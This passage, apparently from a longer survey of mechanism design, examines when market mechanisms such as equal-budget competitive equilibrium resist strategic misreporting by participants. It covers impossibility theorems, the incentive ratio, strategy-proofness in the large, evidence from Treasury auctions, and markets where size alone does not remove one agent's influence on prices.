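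With three or more agents, a strategy-proof and optimal mechanism need not always favour the same person. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein constructed one in which one agent's preferences determine which of the others receives everything. Zhou conjectured that every such mechanism for three or more agents has someone who never gets anything, but Kato and Ohseto's *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies* (2002) gives counterexamples with four or more agents. In their mechanism, any agent can receive the whole supply, though only one does at a time. Momi proves that when there are at least as many goods as agents, every strategy-proof and optimal mechanism always gives everything to one agent. He leaves open what is possible when agents outnumber goods.

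Some results hold for any number of agents and goods. Serizawa extends Hurwicz's theorem to all such economies, and proves a second version that replaces individual rationality with a requirement to treat identical agents alike. Equal-budget equilibrium satisfies this requirement, so it cannot be strategy-proof. Serizawa and Weymark (2002), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, show that no strategy-proof and Pareto optimal mechanism can guarantee every agent a minimum level of consumption, however small.

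Goswami and colleagues offer an intuition for cases where one of the goods serves as money. Strategy-proofness then requires Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which make each agent bear the effect of its report on everyone else. These payments do not generally add up to zero. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out, wasting a surplus is inefficient, but sharing it among the participants gives them a new reason to misreport.

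### How common the conflict is

Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, show that failures are widespread across preference profiles (a profile lists everyone's preferences). An impossibility theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it needs only one profile for which a mechanism fails. Their result covers strategy-proof mechanisms that are also continuous, meaning that small changes in reports cause only small changes in the allocation. In exchange economies with any number of agents and goods, such a mechanism gives non-optimal results on an open and dense set of profiles. This means that there are failures arbitrarily close to every profile, and that each failure persists if preferences change very slightly.

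Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, asks how often someone can gain by misreporting if a mechanism must be Pareto optimal and individually rational. He studies exchange of one good for money, where an agent's utility is its money plus the value it puts on the good. Among economies where all agents would have some money left in competitive equilibrium, those in which someone can gain are dense. A dense set can still be small, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers, so Tierney also proves that this set is not negligible in a stricter topological sense. Two kinds of misreport are enough for these results: a claim to prefer one's initial holdings, as in the proof above, and an arbitrarily small departure from the truth.

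Tierney considers strategy-proofness too strong a requirement because people have to gather information and work out a strategy before they can manipulate, and they will not do this at every opportunity. His results measure how often people could gain by manipulating, but not how much they would gain.

### When nobody can affect prices

Makowski, Ostroy and Segal's *Efficient incentive compatible economies are perfectly competitive* (1999) identifies the economies in which a mechanism can be both truthful and exactly efficient. With a finite number of traders, a mechanism that is Pareto optimal, continuous and anonymous (an agent's name doesn't affect its treatment) is strategy-proof if and only if it is perfectly competitive, meaning that no trader can affect the prices.

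A small market can meet this condition by coincidence. Suppose three agents with budgets of 1 share one unit each of x and y. The first wants to spend half its budget on each good. The second and third care only about the total quantity of x and y they get. Both prices are then 1.5. If the second agent claims to want only x, it gets two thirds of a unit, and the third takes more y. The second cannot change the prices by misreporting, because the third will accept either good when their prices are equal. The second keeps prices steady in the same way if the third misreports, and both do so if the first misreports.

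If the third agent valued x just 1 percent more than y, this balance would no longer hold, and the second agent could gain a little by slightly overstating how much it values x. Makowski, Ostroy and Segal find that perfect competition is possible with finitely many traders but is not generic, meaning that it almost never occurs unless preferences happen to fit together exactly. Defenders of competitive-equilibrium mechanisms therefore usually claim only that these mechanisms are incentive compatible in the large.

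### How much one agent can gain

Chen and colleagues measure the gain from misreporting by the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which an agent can multiply its utility by misreporting while the other agents' reports stay the same. When Cobb–Douglas and Leontief utilities are written so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility, a ratio of 2 means that misreporting can help an agent as much as doubling the bundle it would get by reporting truthfully. In the two-agent example, A's best misreport multiplies its utility by 1.038.

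For Fisher markets, in which budgets are fixed, they prove these limits:

- The ratio is at most 2 if goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never makes an agent buy less of another.
- It is also at most 2 with Leontief utilities.
- It is at most e^(1/e), or about 1.445, with Cobb–Douglas utilities.

The limit for gross substitutes follows from what the agent's new bundle would have cost at the old prices. Some goods become no cheaper after the misreport. The agent spends at most its budget on these at the new prices, so they would have cost no more than its budget at the old prices. Other goods become cheaper, and the remaining agents spend at least as much on these as before. The misreporting agent's share of them, valued at the old prices, therefore does not grow, so it too would have cost at most the agent's budget. Together, the goods in the new bundle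 would have cost at most twice the budget. Chen and colleagues assume that utility does not rise faster than quantity, so the new bundle is at most twice as good.

With Cobb–Douglas utilities, an agent gains most from misreporting when it has a tiny share of all the money and puts a weight of 1/e, about 0.37, on good x and the rest on good y. Suppose a much richer agent spends nearly everything on x, so the first agent is almost the only buyer of y. If the first agent is truthful, it spends 63 percent of its budget on y. If it claims to want almost nothing but x, it still gets nearly all of y for a tiny payment and can spend the rest on x. It then gets e times as much x as before, which multiplies its utility by e^(1/e). An agent with a small budget is therefore not necessarily a price-taker. When the goods are gross substitutes and utility scales with quantity, Chen and colleagues prove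 that misreporting can multiply an agent's utility by at most 2 minus its share of all budgets. This limit is lower for richer agents because they already have much of what they want.

With Leontief utilities, a misreport can make prices jump. In one example, the first agent has two thirds of the money and needs two units of x for each unit of y, while the second has one third and needs two units of y for each unit of x. If both report truthfully, x has a price of 1 and y is free. If the first agent instead claims to need five units of x for every four of y, y has a price of 1 and x is free. The first agent's utility then rises by 25 percent, and the second agent's falls by half.

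Outside these classes, there may be no limit to what an agent can gain by misreporting. Chen and colleagues describe a Fisher market in which the second agent wants one good strongly up to a threshold and much less after that. When that good becomes more expensive, the second agent spends more on it and gives up the other good, so the first agent can buy the other good very cheaply. If the first agent has 1 percent of the money, misreporting multiplies its utility by at least 50.

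In *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, Polak (2018) finds no limit on how much an agent can gain by misreporting in unrestricted exchange economies, even with linear, Leontief or Cobb–Douglas utilities. A misreport can change the value of other agents' goods, and so how much they can buy. In Polak's Cobb–Douglas example, one agent owns all of x and puts equal weight on both goods. The other owns all of y and puts a weight of only ε on x. If the first agent claims to want only x, the price of y falls to zero, the second agent has nothing to spend, and the first receives both goods. When ε is 0.02, the first agent's utility rises tenfold.

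This result depends heavily on which equilibrium the mechanism selects. At the new prices nobody demands y, and the first agent gains so much only because it receives all of y anyway. If it had reported even a tiny weight on y, it would have received almost all of x but still only 0.02 of y, and its utility would have risen by at most a factor of 1.41. In Polak's Leontief example, the "truthful" and "untruthful" reports are the same, so the whole difference comes from comparing the agent's worst equilibrium with its best.

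Polak finds that the ratio is again bounded for Cobb–Douglas utilities if every agent owns some of every good and someone wants each good. The ratio is at most e^(1/e) with two goods, and at most the number of goods when there are more. It reaches about 1.50 in a three-good example where an agent owns only 1 percent of a good that nobody else wants. The agent claims to have little interest in that good, still gets all of it at a tenth of the price, and spends the savings on other goods.

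Chen and colleagues argue that the incentive to misreport in Fisher markets is fairly small, because the extreme cases are unlikely and an agent would need full information about the others to find its best report. They simulated markets of 10 to 30 agents and 10 to 100 goods, with random budgets and preferences, and tried 1,000 random misreports in each. The largest gain was 15 percent, and in some markets none of the misreports was profitable. An agent that calculated its misreport could probably gain more than these random trials found, especially with many goods. A's range of profitable reports also shows that an agent can sometimes gain with only a rough idea of what others want.

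## What incentive compatible in the large means

An agent's gain from misreporting can shrink quickly as a market grows. Suppose the earlier example had ten agents like A, ten like B and ten units of each good. The best misreport would raise an agent's utility by about 0.02 percent, compared with 3.8 percent with just A and B. Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) is a formal standard based on this idea. Equal-budget mechanisms meet it, but several widely used alternatives do not.

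### The example with twenty agents

Each agent has one token, as before, and everyone except one agent like A reports truthfully. The other nine agents of that type spend 6.75 tokens on x, and the ten like B spend 2.5. If the remaining agent reports a weight of a on x, the price of x is (9.25 + a)/10 and the price of y is (10.75 − a)/10. Its true utility is highest when

6.9375(1 − a)(10.75 − a) = 2.4375a(9.25 + a),

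which gives a report of about 0.740. The table repeats the calculation for other market sizes, always with as many units of each good as there are agents of each type.

| Agents of each type | Best reported weight on x | Gain over a truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.583 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 0.694 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.024% |
| 100 | 0.749 | 0.00023% |

When the market becomes ten times larger, the gain falls to roughly a hundredth of its size. If there are k agents of each type and one agent like A understates its weight by a small amount d, the price of x falls by d/k and the price of y rises by d/k. The truthful bundle, (0.75, 0.25), therefore costs 0.5d/k fewer tokens, but the agent's distorted spending lowers its utility by a fraction of about (8/3)d².

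The saving is proportional to d and the harm to d squared, so a small enough misreport always benefits the agent. The net gain is largest when d is about 0.094/k, where it is about 0.023/k². In a market ten times larger, a given misreport saves a tenth as much and the best misreport is a tenth as large, so the maximum net gain is a hundredth of what it was.

Profitable misreporting also becomes harder. With one agent of each type, A gained from any reported weight between about 0.41 and 0.75. With ten of each type, that range narrows to 0.731 to 0.75. A report of 0.583, the best one in the small market, now lowers the agent's utility by 5 percent.

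### The definition of SP-L

A large market can weaken the incentive to misreport, and Roberts and Postlewaite gave conditions for this in 1976. Later work defined approximate truthfulness differently for almost every mechanism. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposes a single definition that applies to auctions, school admissions and pseudo-markets.

The definition applies to mechanisms that work for any number of agents, n, and that treat agents who make the same report alike. Each agent has one of a finite number of types, each of which fully describes an agent's preferences, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the other n − 1 agents' reports are independent draws from a probability distribution m over the types. Let φ_n(r, m) be the lottery over outcomes that an agent faces if it reports type r, and let u_t be the utility function of an agent whose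 true type is t.

A mechanism is SP-L if, for every distribution m that gives each type a positive probability and every ε above zero, there is a market size n₀ such that

u_t[φ_n(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φ_n(r, m)] − ε

for all n of at least n₀ and all types t and r. In words, an agent who has some idea of how common each type of report is, but does not know exactly what the others will report, can expect almost no gain from misreporting once the market is large enough. Azevedo and Budish call a mechanism that fails this test manipulable in the large.

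SP-L is weaker than strategy-proofness in two ways. It allows participants to gain from misreporting, as long as the gain shrinks to zero as the market grows. It also requires truthful reporting to be nearly best only on average, when the others' reports are random, and not against every possible list of reports.

Averaging over random reports matters because one agent can, in rare cases, move a price sharply even in a huge market. Azevedo and Budish give the example of an auction with twice as many identical objects as bidders, in which everyone pays the highest price at which bidders ask for at least as many objects as there are. If every bidder asks for two objects at $100 each, the price is $100. But if one bidder asks for only one, an object is left over and the price falls to zero. This can happen with any number of bidders. However, it requires demand to equal supply exactly, so in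 a large market with random bids, a single bidder is very unlikely to be able to move the price this way.

The requirement that m give every type a positive probability, which economists call full support, excludes agents who are certain of such a coincidence. The agent's uncertainty has to concern bids that could set the price. If the last bidder knows that the others each want two objects and is unsure only whether they will pay $100 or $200, it can still bring the price down to zero, because nobody is bidding between zero and $100. If the others each want four objects and are equally likely to offer $25 or $100, the price is equally likely to be either amount, and one bidder has almost no influence over which it is.

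An agent doesn't need to know the distribution m. For instance, a student may be unsure whether a new course will be popular, and so consider several distributions possible. If truthful reporting is nearly best under each, it is also nearly best for a student who gives each some probability. Azevedo and Budish prove this for any finite number of full-support distributions.

### Between two older standards

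SP-L lies between two other formal definitions of "approximately truthful." All three require truthful reporting to be nearly best in a large market, but they differ in what the other agents may report.

| Standard | Other agents' reports |
|---|---|
| Approximate strategy-proofness, judged ex post | Any list of reports, even if the agent knows it exactly |
| SP-L | Independent random draws from any full-support distribution |
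| Approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility | Random draws from one distribution, which everyone knows to be correct |

The ex post standard is often too strict to be useful. The auction with two objects per bidder fails it, and so do nearly all the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L. The Bayes–Nash standard is too weak, because it makes truthful reporting safe only if agents share the right beliefs about one another and expect one another to be truthful. Under SP-L, an agent in a large market has little reason to misreport even if the others do so systematically, because their false reports are draws from another distribution.

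*Approximate Strategyproofness*, a survey by Lubin and Parkes (2012), sorts measures of this kind by what an agent knows about the others' reports and what the designer assumes about people's preferences. A designer may prepare for the worst possible set of preferences or rely on a single estimate of how common each preference is. SP-L takes an intermediate approach, also described in the survey, in which the designer prepares for the worst distribution but assumes that preferences are independent draws from it. Lubin and Parkes reject the plain Bayes–Nash standard as a guide to practical design because mechanisms built on it work only if the designer's beliefs about the participants are accurate.

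### Why envy-free mechanisms are SP-L

Hammond showed in 1979 that an envy-free mechanism is strategy-proof in an economy with so many agents that each has no weight. For finite markets, Azevedo and Budish prove that every envy-free mechanism that treats identical reports alike is SP-L. An equal-budget equilibrium is envy-free, so their theorem covers it.

The proof, which Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”*, set out in full, splits the gain from misreporting into two parts. Let d be the share of all agents who make each report, including the agent in question. Let P(d | r) be the probability of d if this agent reports r, and let v(r, d) be its true utility from what the mechanism gives to an agent who reports r when the shares are d. If its true type is t, its expected gain from reporting r is

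Σ P(d | t) · [v(r, d) − v(t, d)] + Σ [P(d | r) − P(d | t)] · v(r, d),

where both sums run over all possible values of d.

1. The first sum is the gain from taking another agent's bundle. It keeps the overall shares fixed and compares what the agent gets by telling the truth with what someone who reports r gets. In an envy-free mechanism, the agent never prefers the other bundle, so this part cannot be positive.
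2. There is an exception when nobody has reported r, because there is then no such bundle to compare. Since m gives every type a positive probability, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the market grows.
3. The second sum is the gain from shifting the distribution of reports. With prices, this is the agent's influence on the price. It becomes small because one report hardly changes the probability of each possible d.

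An example with coin tosses shows how small the last part is. Suppose there are only two possible reports, and each of 100 other agents chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. An agent that changes its own report changes the total for each report by one. Each total varies by about five from chance alone, so the change is hard to distinguish from luck. The change makes some totals more likely, and those increases in probability add up to 0.080. Since utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most 0.080 in this way. With 10,000 other agents, the limit is 0.008.

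Agents in an exchange economy start with different goods, so in a competitive equilibrium they may envy those who own more. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”*, therefore compare trades instead of final bundles. No agent envies another's trade, because everyone can choose any trade that balances at the common prices.

Envy-freeness is sufficient for SP-L, but a mechanism can meet both conditions trivially. In an election, everyone gets the same outcome, so nobody envies anyone, and any voting rule that treats voters alike is SP-L. Voters have little reason to misreport only because a single vote almost never matters. Azevedo and Budish therefore also define a strict version, which requires that every type has some false report that would leave the agent clearly worse off under some distribution, even in a very large market. Pseudo-markets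 satisfy it because an agent who falsely claims to want a room it dislikes may well get that room, even though the claim has almost no effect on prices.

### How quickly the gain shrinks

Azevedo and Budish prove that the expected gain in an envy-free mechanism is at most C · n^(−1/2+s), where s can be any positive number, however small, and C is a constant that depends on s and on the distribution of reports. The bound shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of n, the rate in the coin-toss example. If the number of agents rises a hundredfold, the bound falls to about a tenth.

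Budish's approximate equilibrium is not quite envy-free, because its budgets are slightly unequal. If a lottery assigns the budgets, an agent can envy only those with better lottery numbers. Azevedo and Budish call mechanisms with this property envy-free but for tie-breaking. They are also SP-L, but the bound is weaker, at C · n^(−1/4+s). A hundredfold increase in the number of agents reduces it only to about a third of its size.

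The additional step in the proof shows that there is little envy before the lottery. If the range of lottery numbers is divided into K equal bands, each containing nearly the same share of every type's agents, an agent in one band envies nobody in the bands below it. We can therefore compare each band of agents who report t with the band of agents who report r just below it, and find no envy of the lower band. This comparison leaves out only agents at the two ends of the range, and Azevedo and Budish show that the average envy is at most 3/K. Lottery numbers are usually spread evenly enough for K to be nearly the fourth root of the number of agents of the less common type.

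In the example with A and B, the gain from misreporting shrinks much faster than either bound guarantees. Between two agents and twenty, the square root of n grows by a factor of about 3.2, while the gain falls by a factor of about 160. One reason for the difference is that the theorem covers mechanisms in which a slight change in the reports can cause a large change in outcomes. The proof allows for any shift in the distribution to take an agent from its worst outcome to its best, whereas in the example a shift changes the prices only a little.

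*Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies* (Watt, 2022) explains when one person has little effect on prices in a large market where people pay with ordinary money. It also gives an example where one buyer has a large effect. There are N units of a good and N buyers. All but one of the buyers want a single unit, which they value at 1, and the last buyer wants 2 − p units at a price of p. If everyone is truthful, the price is 1 and the last buyer gets one unit. If the last buyer instead claims to want a single unit and to value it at almost nothing, the price has to fall almost to zero for all N units to sell. The last buyer still gets one unit but pays almost nothing for it, however large N is.

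The problem is that the other buyers' demand does not respond to the price between 0 and 1. Watt calls demand strongly monotone if it always responds to price by at least some minimum amount. He proves that if buyers are drawn at random from a population whose average demand has this property, one agent's influence on the price is roughly proportional to 1/N. The expected gain from the best misreport then shrinks at a rate of 1/N^(1−s) for any positive s, faster than the rate for envy-free mechanisms in general.

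In the example with A and B, the gain shrinks even faster, at a rate of 1/N², because an agent can influence the price only by accepting a worse mix of goods. With indivisible goods, an agent can sometimes change its report without changing what it gets. It then loses nothing by trying to influence the price, so its gain may shrink no faster than its influence.

In *Strategyproofness in the Large as a Desideratum for Market Design* (2011), an early version of their paper, Azevedo and Budish consider smooth mechanisms, in which small changes in the distribution of reports never change outcomes much. If such a mechanism is SP-L, then in a large enough market no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by misreporting, even if it knows exactly what the others have reported.

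### Mechanisms that even a price taker would game

Strategy-proofness in the large (SP-L) distinguishes two ways a mechanism can fail to be strategy-proof. In some mechanisms, only an agent who can influence prices gains from a false report, and this incentive fades as the market grows. In others, even a price taker gains, so adding participants does not remove the incentive to misreport.

In a uniform-price auction of identical objects, every winner pays the market-clearing price, while in a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. Suppose an object is worth $100 to a bidder and the clearing price will be $90 whatever this bidder does. In the uniform-price auction, a truthful bid of $100 wins the object for $90, and no other bid does better. In the pay-as-bid auction, the truthful bidder pays $100 and gains nothing, whereas a bid of $91 wins the object with a profit of $9. The economist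 Milton Friedman used this difference to argue for uniform-price auctions of government debt, although neither kind of auction is strategy-proof.

A price taker can also game some mechanisms that have no prices. The Boston mechanism for assigning school places considers everyone's first choices before anyone's second, as Harvard's 1977 housing rule did. Azevedo and Budish describe two schools that each have places for one sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students list the first school at the top and one third list the second, so both schools fill up in the first round. Students who list the first school at the top have a one-quarter chance of getting in, and those who list the second have a one-half chance. A student whose utility is 100 for the first school, 60 for the second and 0 for neither gets an expected utility of 25 from telling the truth and 30 from listing the second school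 first. To work this out, the student only needs to know how popular the schools are, which parents can often find out.

Course auctions in which students bid with points have the same weakness. Suppose a student has 90 points, likes three courses equally and truthfully bids 30 on each. If each course takes 60 points to get into, the student gets none of them, but would have won a place by bidding all 90 on one course. A pseudo-market avoids this problem because the centre spends the student's tokens at the final prices.

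Harvard Business School used a draft, in which a computer picks one course per round for each student from the student's ranking. A student can gain by ranking a popular second choice above a less popular favourite, because the favourite will still have places in the next round. The table shows how Azevedo and Budish classify these and some other mechanisms. In the probabilistic serial mechanism (second row), everyone builds up probability of getting their favourite remaining object at the same rate until no objects are left.

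| Task | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Selling identical objects | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Giving each person one object | Boston mechanism | Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market; probabilistic serial mechanism |
| Giving each person several objects | Points auction; Harvard Business School draft | Budish's approximate equilibrium; pseudo-markets for several objects |
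| Exchanging goods | | Competitive equilibrium |

A mechanism that is manipulable in the large can still lead to good outcomes if people misreport in the right way. Some economists have defended the Boston mechanism on these grounds, because students who feel strongly about a popular school can take the risk of listing it first. Azevedo and Budish show that a centre can usually replace such a mechanism with one that is SP-L and has almost the same outcomes in a large market. Students report their true preferences instead of working out a strategy. The centre calculates how common each type is among the reports, then plays the original game for each student, using the strategy that would be best if everyone knew those proportions.

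For the Boston mechanism, the result is close to Hylland and Zeckhauser's pseudo-market, with chances of admission in place of prices. The theorem requires outcomes to change only slightly when people's beliefs change slightly, a condition that auctions can violate. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that participants may find such a mechanism hard to understand and struggle to report how strongly they prefer one school to another.

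### Evidence from government securities auctions

Governments sell bonds through both pay-as-bid and uniform-price auctions, so bidding in the two can be compared. If SP-L is a good guide, bidders should offer much less than the securities are worth to them in pay-as-bid auctions, but not in large uniform-price auctions. Azevedo and Budish find this pattern in earlier research. Hortaçsu and McAdams (2010) found that bidders shaded their bids considerably in the Turkish treasury's pay-as-bid auctions. Kastl (2011) and Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang (2015) found negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, even with as few as 13 bidders.

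Thirteen is far below the number that the general bounds suggest is enough. But economists cannot observe what a bond is worth to a bidder, so they have to estimate it from the bids using a model of how people bid. SP-L also assumes that each agent knows its own preferences, but a bond's value depends partly on its resale price, which other bidders may know more about. The studies therefore support the predicted difference between the two methods more directly than they support SP-L in general.

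Friedman also expected uniform pricing to attract more bidders. In a pay-as-bid auction, someone who cannot predict the clearing price may pay too much or win nothing, so amateurs stay away and professional dealers face less competition. The US Treasury adopted uniform-price auctions in the mid-1990s, and Malvey and Archibald (1998) found that participation broadened afterward. Jegadeesh (1993) found that pay-as-bid auctions reduced the Treasury's revenue during the "Salomon squeeze" of 1991, when the bank Salomon Brothers controlled much of an issue of Treasury notes.

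Brenner, Galai and Sade (2009) found that countries with uniform-price auctions tended to score higher on economic freedom and ease of doing business, while pay-as-bid auctions were more common where corruption was higher. This is weaker evidence, because a country's institutions may influence its choice of auction instead of the other way round.

Azevedo and Budish also cite evidence that people misreport under the other mechanisms in the left-hand column of the table, including those for allocating courses, and that this makes the results less efficient or less fair. They describe the record of SP-L mechanisms as positive but incomplete.

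### How large is large enough

"Approximately truthful in a large market" is arguably too vague to rely on. The definition of SP-L is exact, but it describes behavior as the number of agents grows without limit, while any real institution has a fixed number of participants. The market size n₀ also depends on the distribution of reports, so no single number is large enough for every set of beliefs, and the constant C in the bounds may be large. A university with 1,000 students cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a student could gain a lot or almost nothing by misreporting.

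Azevedo and Budish accept much of this. They write that there is rarely a "simple bright-line answer", and that even detailed studies of a single mechanism seldom show whether 1,000 participants are enough. The double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit bids, is an exception. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) showed that when each trader buys or sells one unit and values are spread evenly over a range, six buyers and six sellers are enough to bring the market within one percent of full efficiency.

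They reply that economists in other fields make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether to treat firms or consumers as price takers. A designer can support the judgement with data or simulations from the market. They also offer SP-L mainly as a minimum requirement. If even a price taker would misreport, a large market will not solve the problem, and the designer could usually have avoided it without giving up much. Satisfying SP-L is sufficient only if the market is large enough for participants to behave like price takers.

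The size of the gain also matters less if manipulation takes effort, as Tierney argued. Azevedo and Budish point out that if manipulation requires some fixed effort, however small, then under an SP-L mechanism the gain does not justify that effort once the market is large enough. The most sophisticated participant's advantage over a truthful agent is then also too small to justify the effort.

Exact strategy-proofness would not guarantee truthful reports either. Truthful reporting is always best for US medical graduates in the system that matches them to hospitals, but a survey by Rees-Jones (2015) found that some misreport their preferences, partly because they misunderstand the system. Laboratory experiments have also found misreporting in strategy-proof mechanisms, although less than in mechanisms that are easy to manipulate. People misreport less when they can easily see why telling the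 truth is best, so truthful reporting may depend on how well an institution explains its mechanism as well as on how many people take part.

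## When a large market is not enough

New participants weaken an agent's influence in a market only if they compete for the goods it wants and respond to the prices of those goods. Some markets can therefore grow without limit while one agent keeps all its influence. People usually base the case for truthful reporting on the number of participants. *On the Design of Stochastic Electricity Auctions* (2026), for example, says that agents have an incentive to report their true valuations if an auction has "sufficiently many participants".

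### Two ways for a market to grow

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that the most an agent can gain by misstating its demand goes to zero in two cases. In one, the economy grows by replication, with every agent and its holdings copied the same number of times. In the other, the economy approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices vary continuously, so a small change in what agents demand causes only a small change in prices.

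When neither condition holds, an agent can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose agents C and D each have one token in a market with two units of x and three of y. C has a utility of x^0.25 · y^0.75, and D has Leontief preferences, wanting x and y only in equal amounts. If both report truthfully, C gets 0.72 units of x and 1.72 of y. If C claims to put a weight of 0.99 on x, it gets almost one unit of x and almost two of y, which is more of both goods than it gets by reporting truthfully.

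Now suppose that more agents like D join, and that each brings one more unit of each good to the supply.

| Agents like D | C's bundle under a truthful report | C's bundle after reporting 0.99 | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.72, 1.72) | (1.00, 2.00) | 21% |
| 10 | (0.54, 1.54) | (1.00, 2.00) | 42% |
| 100 | (0.50, 1.50) | (1.00, 2.00) | 47% |

C's gain rises as the market grows. Agents like D always buy x and y together, so their demand depends only on the price of a pair. Only C responds to how that price is split between the two goods, so C's report determines the split. With 100 agents like D, truthful reports lead to prices of about 0.50 for each good, and C's false report changes them to 0.995 and 0.005. A pair then costs about half a percent more, so each of the other agents gets about half a percent less. Together they lose half a unit of each good, which goes to C.

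Copying every agent has the opposite effect. With ten agents like C, ten like D, 20 units of x and 30 of y, one agent like C can gain only about 0.02 percent by misreporting. When its false report lowers the price of y, the other nine agents like C buy more y and push the price back up.

The market with a single C also fails the continuity condition. As agents like D make up almost the whole market, the supply approaches one unit of each good per agent. In the limit, any two prices that add up to 1 clear the market. A market very slightly different from the limit may have only one pair of clearing prices, which could be anywhere in that range. This doesn't contradict the theorem that equal-budget mechanisms are SP-L, because that theorem averages over random reports, and a large random crowd would almost certainly contain many agents like C.

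### Prices and budgets that jump

A jump in prices matters little if the market is unlikely to be near it. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) studies electricity markets in which the supply price rises in steps. A consumer gains by understating her demand only if this moves total demand across a step, so the other consumers' total demand must already be very close to a step. With n consumers whose demand is uncertain, the chance of this is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the largest possible gain falls at the same rate, so a hundred times as many consumers would reduce that gain to about a tenth.

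It is harder to know in advance whether a market has such jumps. Watt points out that a designer may struggle to check the continuity condition because it describes equilibrium prices, not the preferences that produce them. The early theorems also do not specify how quickly the gains shrink. Watt's own condition, that demand always responds to prices by some minimum amount, is easier to interpret. Agents like D violate it because some price changes do not affect what they buy.

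An agent's budget can also jump when its report changes. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (2026) analyses a mechanism for assigning tasks to workers in which the centre uses the workers' reports to adjust their budgets until the allocation is balanced. In a simple case with two tasks, the centre gives the first task to the workers who report the highest value for it relative to the second. A worker who prefers the first task but ranks too low can get it by exaggerating that relative value, however many workers there are. Prices stabilise as the market grows, but each worker's budget still depends on its own report. The usual argument that agents gain little from misreporting in a large market therefore requires budgets that they cannot change by misreporting.

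### When many agents misreport

Postlewaite and Roberts show that a single agent has little to gain from misreporting, but many small misreports could still add up. Jackson (1992) addressed part of this problem by showing, as Watt explains, that under the same continuity condition an agent's best report approaches the truth, so agents who misreport optimally do so only slightly.

According to *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies* (Jackson and Kremer, 2003), if there are finitely many possible types, truthful reporting is exactly optimal in a large enough economy, whatever the others report. In the earlier example with ten agents like A and ten like B, if the others are truthful, an agent like A gains only by reporting a weight between 0.731 and its true weight of 0.75. If the centre accepted weights only in steps of 0.05, no false report would fall within that range. As the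 economy grows, the range of profitable false reports shrinks until it contains none of the finitely many types an agent could falsely report.

Without such a list, the outcome depends on what agents believe about one another. *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1997) allows an agent to report any demand function that does at least as well as the truth in some situation the agent finds plausible. It identifies conditions under which every market-clearing outcome of the reported economy approaches a competitive equilibrium of the true one. An earlier version, *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (Jackson and Manelli, 1994), makes clear that these conditions include restrictions on beliefs.

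A restriction of this kind is necessary. Suppose a market has equal numbers of agents like C and D, but every agent like C mistakenly thinks the others are all like D. Each agent like C then reports a weight of 0.99 and gets almost one unit of x and two of y, instead of 0.72 and 1.72. Each agent like D gets 1.00 pairs instead of 1.28. The result is the same however many agents there are, because the misreports all push prices in the same direction.

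### Shares instead of headcount

The number of agents is also misleading when some are much bigger than others. With ten agents like A and ten like B, one agent like A could gain only 0.024 percent. If a single agent with ten tokens replaced the ten like A, it would still face ten agents like B, but it would be in the same position as A in the two-agent market and could gain 3.8 percent.

Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, therefore measure the size of a Fisher market by dividing the total budget by the largest individual budget. If 1,000 agents have one token each and one agent has 1,000, the market has a size of 2, which is no larger than the market with just A and B.

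Equal budgets do not guarantee small influence either, because a good may have few buyers. A market could consist of 1,000 separate pairs of agents like A and B, each pair with its own two goods that nobody else wants. Its size is 2,000 by Cole and Tao's measure, but every agent can still gain 3.8 percent. A university with thousands of students could face a similar problem if it offered many specialised seminars that each interested only two or three students.

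Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, deal with this by considering the largest share of any good that an agent receives. When goods are gross substitutes, their upper bound on the gain from misreporting falls linearly with this share, and the gain becomes negligible if the share does.

The reason is easiest to see when the other agents spend a fixed number of tokens on each good, as Cobb–Douglas agents do.

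1. Suppose an agent receives at most a share s of any good. At the original prices, the others' spending accounts for at least 1 − s of the price of each good.
2. Whatever the agent reports, the others spend the same amounts, so no price can fall below 1 − s times its original level.
3. The agent's new bundle costs no more than its budget at the new prices. At the original prices, it would therefore have cost at most 1/(1 − s) times the budget.
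4. If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, the agent's utility can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s).

In the market with twenty agents, an agent like A gets 7.5 percent of all x, so the limit on its gain is about 8 percent. The most it can actually gain is only 0.024 percent, because an agent cannot bring prices down to that minimum and still buy what it wants.

A small share offers no such protection when agents need goods in fixed proportions. With 100 agents like D, agent C gets about 0.5 percent of all x and 1.5 percent of all y, and still gains 47 percent. *How profitable are strategic behaviors in a market?* (2011) studies markets where all agents have Leontief preferences, like D's, and finds that the worst-case gain is "insensitive to market sizes". Adding agents therefore does not rule out large gains in such markets, though this result does not show that they are common.

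An agent can also influence prices because of what it knows. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* considers a market in which a few producers have private information. Other traders can infer this information from the producers' behaviour, so a producer can affect prices by acting as if it had different information. Replicating the economy reduces the importance of each producer's information, called its informational size. Adding only uninformed buyers need not reduce it, because the same few producers would still hold all the private information.

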